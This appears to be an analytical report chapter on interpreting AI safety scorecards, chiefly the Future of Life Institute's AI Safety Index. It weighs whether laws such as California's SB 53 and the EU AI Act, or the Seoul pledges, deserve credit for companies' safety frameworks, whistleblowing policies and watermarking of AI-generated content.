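SaferAI narrowed its scope to safety frameworks after its first ratings in 2024. A company with a large research output could therefore score lower in the second round without having stopped any of its work.

Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed so that outsiders can track changes, but this can only hold from the second round onwards, so comparisons within that period are much safer. SaferAI's score for xAI fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% in the later assessment. Between the two assessments, xAI replaced its draft framework with a final one. A reader can check the change in score against the two texts, but a few judgement calls could explain a two-point difference.

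Stanford's transparency index has the same problem. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, gives average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, though Stanford's own figure for 2025 is 41. The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and it assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Anyone who credited a 2024 law with the rise, or blamed a 2025 law for the fall, would first have to rule out those changes as the cause.

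### Weakened pause commitments

The written findings are better evidence than the scores, because a reader can compare one version of a promise with the next. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers identified weaker pause commitments at four companies:

- **Anthropic** replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- **OpenAI** left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
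- **Google DeepMind** in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- **Meta** backslid on its own commitments.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, says on the Future of Life Institute's web page that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The documents allow a milder reading, since a company that might not pause has not said it would release an unsafe model.

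Anthropic's grade for frameworks rose from C+ to B- even though it had weakened its most burdensome commitment. One reviewer in the same edition judged that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers also credited Anthropic's detailed definitions, its responsible scaling officer and its outside reviews of risk reports. A reader who looked only at the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger and would miss the one it had weakened.

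The retreat happened as legal deadlines approached. SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company might remove a promise to avoid a later fine for breaking it. The dates and documents give this explanation limited support. OpenAI's last update came before legislators had written SB 53's duties, though the EU duties were less than four months away. Anthropic made its change in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. But by then it had a separate document for its legal duties, so the state may have had little power to enforce the pause pledge in the older policy.

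Competition is the better-supported explanation, because the companies' own conditions refer to competitors. One reviewer described a provision, common to all the developers, that doesn't require strict application when competitors don't follow similar practices. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could let standards weaken collectively. However, SaferAI supplied evidence for the institute's Safety Frameworks domain, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

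These changes affect how much credit regulators get. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards but doesn't require it to stop. At Seoul, governments had obtained a promise from companies, including all four of these, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Despite that pledge, the companies weakened their pause commitments, which no law enforces, while they kept publishing frameworks, which California now requires of large developers. We would expect this pattern if legal force mattered, although what the companies would lose by pausing would also explain it.

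The companies could reply that a pause by one developer achieves little if others continue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The institute's panel disagrees with this reasoning and argues that companies should honour their pledges unilaterally.

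The disagreement is over whether one company's pause would reduce the danger or only give the lead to a less careful competitor. If the companies are right that it would only give up the lead, their retreat is weaker evidence that they don't care about safety, and a binding rule for everyone would deserve the credit for any pause that followed. Either way, a company that made an unconditional promise and later added conditions should lose credit for the original promise.

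xAI's framework shows how the choice of starting point can reverse the verdict. Measured against the draft, the final version was weaker, because xAI had dropped its thresholds for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute listed the same final version as progress in December 2025, because xAI had formalised and published its framework. Both descriptions are accurate. A reader who credits the approaching EU and Californian rules with getting xAI to finish its framework should also ask whether xAI dropped the thresholds for the same reason.

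### Mistral's rank and European law

Mistral came last in July 2026 with a score of 0.33. The institute calls this "European dissonance" because the EU is a leader in regulating AI safety but its top AI company scored worst. However, Mistral's rank is poor evidence that the EU AI Act doesn't work.

The EU's duties apply to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so a company's location doesn't determine whether the law covers it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell there and took the top three places. If ranks could measure the Act's effect, these three results would count in its favour as much as Mistral's would count against it.

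The Act's strictest duties also apply only to models with systemic risk. If none of Mistral's models are in that class, its F for Safety Frameworks reflects that it had no duty to write one. If any are, Mistral may have filed a framework with the AI Office.

Mistral entered the Index in July 2026, so it has no score from before the duties began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, after the evidence cutoff for that edition. A fairer test would compare Mistral's July 2026 score with one from an edition well after enforcement began, using the same indicators.

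Some of the factors that lowered Mistral's score fall outside the Act's main duties. Reviewers criticised its leaders for playing down frontier risk, an attitude that regulators can't change just by requiring a risk assessment. The institute also cited weak results on safety benchmarks.

Mistral's rank does support a narrower conclusion. Mistral had signed the EU Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by June 2026, so neither European regulators, nor the governments at Seoul, nor Mistral itself can claim credit for a public safeguard at the company.

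Evidence that favours the Act needs the same care. Exame reports that companies that signed the EU Code tend to score slightly higher on transparency. Signing may have made them more open, but companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

### Whether the ratings changed what companies did

Scorecard publishers hope to influence the companies they grade, and any such influence would complicate comparisons between editions. Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment can encourage companies to improve by affecting their reputations, and that a strong commitment by one company undermines other companies' claims that such a commitment is impractical. The Future of Life Institute says it aims to strengthen the incentives for responsible development.

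A grade can hurt a company's reputation, most obviously through press coverage. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) told Fortune readers that tech companies wouldn't be proud of the December report card. But coverage is evidence only that people heard about the grades, and a company can tolerate an embarrassing headline.

The institute's recommendations allow a better test. In December it told each company how to improve, and the July edition records what had changed about seven months later:

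| Company | Some of December's recommendations | What the July edition reported |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answer the survey; improve safety evaluations | Answered the survey; ran more internal and outside evaluations, but none on manipulation |
| Anthropic | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones | The institute made the same recommendation again |
| OpenAI | Lobby less against state safety laws | Reviewers criticised its shifting position on legislation in Illinois |
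| Google DeepMind | Clarify how internal bodies act when a model passes a threshold | Still unclear which body can halt a release |
| xAI | Assign responsibility for managing risk | No defined decision-making authority; stopped answering the survey |
| Z.ai | Publish a framework and a whistleblower policy | Neither published |
| DeepSeek | Publish a framework; answer the survey | Neither done |
| Alibaba Cloud | Publish a framework; answer the survey | Neither done |

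Meta is the only company in the table that clearly moved in the direction the institute recommended, and its score rose the most. The Index might have contributed, but Meta also changed its AI leadership, which reviewers linked to its new attitude toward risk. SB 53 could also explain the additional evaluations. Comparing the two editions does not show which of these caused the changes.

Anthropic's whistleblower policy is a more promising case. In December, the institute reported that Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it soon, and by July Anthropic had published it. Anthropic had also answered the institute's survey for the December edition, in which 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing. Those questions may have prompted the promise, but the December grades can't have, because Anthropic made the promise before seeing them. Anthropic may also have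 been responding to SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which were about to take effect, or to OpenAI, which had already published its own policy.

Of the five companies that scored below 1.2 in December, only Meta improved its score. xAI's score fell by 0.52 and DeepSeek's by 0.55, the two largest falls in the Index. If poor grades reliably led to improvement, the lowest-scoring companies should have improved the most. The grading changed between editions, so these falls don't prove that the companies' practices got worse, but they also provide no evidence that low scores pushed companies to improve.

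Companies can also respond to a rating by withdrawing from it. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but stopped in 2026. Stanford's index shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Its average rose by 21 points between the first and second editions, possibly in response to the ratings, but then far fewer companies agreed to submit a report and the average dropped most of the way back. Part of the rise may have come from companies helping to prepare the reports rather than from a lasting change in what they were willing to disclose.

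The strongest evidence that a rater influenced a company comes from G42, which credited SaferAI and METR with helping to shape its framework. They did so through direct advice, before SaferAI had scored the finished text. A reader could credit a published grade with a change only if the company said it acted because of the criticism, or if the change soon followed an edition, matched a specific recommendation and could not be explained by a law, new leader or competitor. Neither Meta's improvements nor Anthropic's policy meets that standard.

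## Three safeguards worked from score to verdict

Most questions about credit concern one practice, and an overall grade rarely answers them. Published safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and marks on AI-generated content are useful examples because the AI Safety Index covers all three and each has a different history. For each practice, a reader looks up what the scorecards report, finds out when each company first had it and what law or pledge applied then, and looks for any missing evidence. The reader then writes the strongest sentence the evidence supports.

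### Published safety frameworks

The scorecards reliably show which companies had a framework. SaferAI rated the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The July 2026 Index covers five of those twelve, and its other four companies had none.

They are a poor guide to when each company started. For each company, the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet gives the date of the current version, which can be years after the first:

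| Company | Date on the grading sheet | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 April 2026 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | By August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | By August 2024 |
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | February 2025 |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | February 2025, as a draft |

Anthropic published the first framework, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. A reader who mistook the sheet's dates for starting dates would put OpenAI first and Anthropic last, and conclude that Anthropic wrote its framework after the law took effect.

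METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is more useful for the history because METR has updated it. The August 2024 version compared three companies' policies, and the December 2025 version compares twelve. Most of the twelve companies therefore probably published their policies after the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and all did so before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

Companies pledged at Seoul to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Meta and G42 published theirs that month, and xAI released a draft. Three releases so close to the deadline are good evidence that the pledge affected their timing. They are weaker evidence that it led the companies to write frameworks, since a company that was already writing one would also have aimed to publish by the summit.

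The pledge was not enough by itself to make companies publish. Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise as Meta and had still published nothing by June 2026. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published by December 2025, which leaves eight, but Stelling and colleagues name only six that had not. The two counts would both be right if Stelling and colleagues included only the original sixteen signatories and two of the four later ones had also failed to publish.

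In the Index, five of the seven signatories have a public framework, and the two companies that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, do not. We would expect this pattern if the pledge worked, but also if companies that already planned to publish were more willing to sign. Nine companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

Not every framework contained what governments had asked for. The Seoul commitments centred on thresholds for severe risk, but by METR's count three of the twelve frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have no capability thresholds. METR also notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere's list includes malware and discriminatory outputs. A company could set thresholds in some other form, so the lack of capability thresholds doesn't prove that these three broke their commitments.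 But a reader shouldn't credit the pledge with more than the publication of a framework until they have read the framework.

The evidence supports these statements:

- Anthropic published the first framework when no law or pledge required one, using a concept that METR says it introduced.
- Meta, G42 and xAI probably released theirs in February 2025 because they had promised governments to publish by then.
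- Mistral and Z.ai promised a public framework and had not published one by 3 June 2026.
- SB 53 didn't require any of the twelve first frameworks, although a company that published in late 2025 may have been preparing for it.

The statement about Mistral and Z.ai rests almost entirely on the scorecards' list of which companies had a framework. The other statements rest on version histories, the text of the pledge and the dates of the law.

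### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out how people inside a company can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, is the main campaigner for publishing these policies. It argues that insiders may be the first to notice dangers and need to know whether it is safe to report them internally. By its figures, 75% of successful cases at the US securities regulator in 2021 came from people who had first reported internally, as did 95% of the retaliation cases the regulator documented.

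Only the Index covers the subject in detail. It finds that two of its nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a policy. The institute's staff also scored the quality of each company's arrangements on 29 items, such as anonymous reporting and deadlines for a reply. These are the results for the five highest-scoring companies, with the main entries from the institute's record of how each treats people who speak up:

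| Company | Public policy? | Quality, out of 10 | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but only for breaches of its scaling policy | 5.7 | Gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024; no reported retaliation since mid-2025 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | Two former staff brought tribunal claims; a judge dismissed one, and Google disputes the other |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed an erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
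| Meta | Only a harassment policy | 4.7 | Is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | Staff leaked documents about a project that recorded employees' faces |

Google DeepMind scores higher than OpenAI, although it has published no policy, because the institute counted the details Google DeepMind gave in the company survey. The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so Google DeepMind would have lost most of its 5.6 if it had not answered. The quality score therefore partly measures willingness to answer questions.

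The reviewers thought the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies. The evidence for this varies in strength. The claim that the judge dismissed came from a sales employee who had reported a manager's sexual misconduct, and Alibaba's case dates from 2021 and concerns a sexual assault complaint. Both are evidence of how a large employer treats complaints, but weak evidence of whether an engineer could report a dangerous model. The Meta case is stronger evidence. An arbitration ruling bars the former director from promoting her book or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta also scored zero on whether its policy exempts safety reports from non-disclosure agreements, which fits its conduct.

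#### When the two companies published

The grading sheets could mislead a reader on dates here too. They date Anthropic's policy to February 2026 in one place and to 24 March 2026 in another, both after SB 53 took effect, which would make publication look like a response to a law already in force. However, AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) is dated 18 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect.

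OpenAI published first, in October 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reports that the company got into trouble that May over a policy that made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. Whistleblowers asked the securities regulator to investigate, and OpenAI dropped the policy. AIWI (2025) and *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, both link OpenAI's publication to the public pressure that followed. They belong to the same campaign, so they count as one account. That account is consistent with the five-month gap, and no frontier AI law existed at the time that could explain the publication instead. OpenAI's critics and former staff therefore deserve much of the credit for publication.

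On 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI (2026) published a revised version of its *Raising Concerns Policy*. The timing suggests that the law prompted the revision, and comparing the two texts would show how far. The policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This is far broader than the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers, so the law doesn't account for the breadth. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version for giving few specific protections and for sending reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The institute gave OpenAI 3 out of 10 for having an impartial person receive reports, so the revision may not have solved the problem with the legal team's role.

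Anthropic's case is harder because several influences came close together. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign asking companies to publish, and more than 35 people signed on, including former AI company employees. The July edition of the Index made the same request. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections. Anthropic published in December.

AIWI describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". That seems right about scandal, but a law with whistleblower provisions was two weeks away, and AIWI had been pressing for five months. The campaign alone can't explain the result, because it named five companies that had not published, and eleven months later Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still hadn't. According to The Information, one company, which AIWI has not identified, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist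 letter.

Anthropic's published policy also falls short of the request. In *AI Companies*, AIWI asked for complete documents that set out who is protected, what they can report, how investigations work and how to report outside the company. Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and policies it had not published cover everything else. The policy is fairly specific within that scope. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider, and reports go to the company's responsible scaling officer, or to its president if they concern that officer.

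#### What the law asks for

SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported. The Future of Life Institute quotes both provisions, but neither requires a company to publish its policy.

The EU Code of Practice comes closer, since its examples of a healthy risk culture include making the whistleblower policy readily available to workers, for instance on the company's website. For a company that signed the Code, a reader could code publication as a voluntary way of meeting a duty, or as having no official request, since the Code only gives it as an example. Google DeepMind and Mistral signed but have not published their policies, so the suggestion has had limited effect. The EU AI Act separately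 protects people who report breaches of the Act. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, dates that protection from August 2026, after the Index stopped collecting evidence. Anyone relying on this date should check the Act.

A policy's wording can show a law's influence even when the dates don't. Meta told the institute that it was developing a channel for staff to report breaches of its own framework, as well as catastrophic risks that create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, a phrase SB 53 also uses. California probably deserves the credit for including catastrophic risks, while including framework breaches is closer to Meta's choice.

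The strongest claim the evidence supports about OpenAI is that it published a policy in October 2024, before any frontier AI law required one and probably because of a scandal over its exit agreements. The strongest claim about Anthropic is that it chose to publish part of its policy shortly before SB 53 took effect, after requests from campaigners and in a scorecard. The evidence doesn't show which of these influences mattered most.

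The Index contributed more here than it did for frameworks. It showed who had published, described the contents and collected the incidents. But AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality, so agreement between the campaign and the Index isn't independent confirmation. The dates, which determine how much credit California gets, came from other sources.

### Marks on AI-generated content

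Companies can mark AI output with a visible label, metadata (information attached to a file) or a watermark (a hidden pattern in the content itself). The Index is the only one of the three scorecards that assesses these methods, and it covers them all with a single indicator.

The Future of Life Institute praises Google DeepMind for strong watermark protection. The company's system, SynthID, embeds a pattern in images. In text, it slightly changes which word fragments the model chooses, and a detector can recognise the result. Google had opened the text detector only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers. OpenAI attaches metadata to images, but users can remove it by accident or on purpose. It has also developed a text watermark but hasn't released it, because people could tamper with it and it might stigmatise non-native English speakers. Meta puts visible labels and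 invisible marks on photorealistic images made with its assistant. The institute found no marking at Anthropic, xAI or Mistral.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all get a "Yes" based on one shared entry, which describes China's 2025 labelling standard and includes a note that the government has acted against companies that don't comply. The entry contains nothing about what any of the three companies does. Their "Yes" therefore means that the law requires a system, whereas Google DeepMind's means that the institute found a working one.

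#### What applied, and when

China regulated this first. Its rules on deep synthesis, the official term for AI-generated or altered media, date from January 2023. They require providers to embed marks in the content, add prominent ones where it could confuse people, and keep system logs, and they forbid anyone to remove the marks. The standard that took effect in September 2025 specifies where visible labels must appear and what the metadata must contain, including the provider's name or code and a unique number for the content.

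Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023. No law in its main markets required it, but Google was one of seven companies that had promised the White House a month earlier to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. A system like this probably takes longer than a month to build, so the pledge is unlikely to have started the project, although it may have brought the announcement forward. A research paper or internal plan from before July 2023 would help settle whether the project began before the pledge.

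Laws in Google's main markets came later:

- **European Union.** The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. As enacted, this duty applies from 2 August 2026.
- **California.** The AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users. It was due to start in January 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 August 2026.

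The EU has been revising the Act's timetable, so both dates need checking against the official texts, especially for products that were already on sale in Europe.

When the Index's evidence closed on 3 June 2026, Google DeepMind's watermarking therefore fell under "enacted but not yet in force", and an earlier pledge to a government was on record. Two months later, the same watermark would count as required. If a later edition of the Index praises Google DeepMind for it again, that praise will be partly for complying with the law and partly for the company's own choice.

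The indicator already mixes voluntary and legally required marking across countries. In June 2026, American companies that marked images did so ahead of the law or because of a promise, whereas the law required Chinese companies to mark images in services they offered at home. It would be wrong to credit both with the same initiative, but also wrong to give the Chinese companies no credit, because a company can label its content more thoroughly than the standard demands. The Index doesn't have the evidence to show whether any did.

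It also applies the term "watermarking" unevenly. OpenAI's image entry reads "No watermarking" because the company relies on metadata. But the hidden label that China's 2025 standard requires is also metadata, and the standard makes marks embedded in the content optional. The older deep synthesis rules do ask for embedded marks, and Chinese companies must add visible labels too, so the Chinese requirements are stricter overall. Still, part of the gap between OpenAI's entry and DeepSeek's exists because the institute described similar techniques differently.

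#### Evidence a reader can collect

Readers can test this safeguard themselves, which is rarely possible with the others, by generating an image with each company's service, checking the file for the required metadata, and repeating the test from another country. If Alibaba's service labels images inside China but not outside it, Chinese law is the likely cause. If it labels them everywhere, the company has gone further than the law requires or has found it cheaper to run one system. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release their models for others to run. The Chinese rules apply to whoever provides the service, so the same model on someone else's server may produce unmarked text.

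The companies that were not marking their output in June 2026 can help test the effect of the new laws. If xAI, which runs an image generator, starts marking its output around August 2026, that will be strong evidence that the EU and Californian laws caused the change. Anthropic's models mainly produce text, which only the European duty covers, so if Anthropic starts marking its output, the European law would be the likelier cause.

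On present evidence, Google DeepMind marked AI-generated images before any law in its main markets required it, after Google had promised the US government to work on the problem. The Index showed that the safeguard existed, and dated documents supplied the history. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were legally required to label content in China. The Index identified that law but does not establish how well each company labeled its content, so their products still have to be tested.

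### Which claims a scorecard can support

| Claim | Can a scorecard support it? | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral had no public safety framework on 3 June 2026 | Yes, alone | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy on 3 June 2026 | Yes, alone | Nothing |
| Anthropic had a framework before any law required one | With added evidence | The first version and the dates of the laws |
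| The Seoul commitments affected when Meta published its framework | With added evidence | The pledge's deadline and Meta's publication date |
| SB 53 shaped Meta's planned reporting channel | With added evidence | The wording of the law and of Meta's plan |
| DeepSeek labels its AI-generated content | With added evidence | Samples of its output |
| Google would have built its watermark without the White House pledge | No | Internal records from before July 2023, and even these might not settle it |
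| A company with a higher grade did more on its own initiative | No | A separate history for each practice behind the grade |
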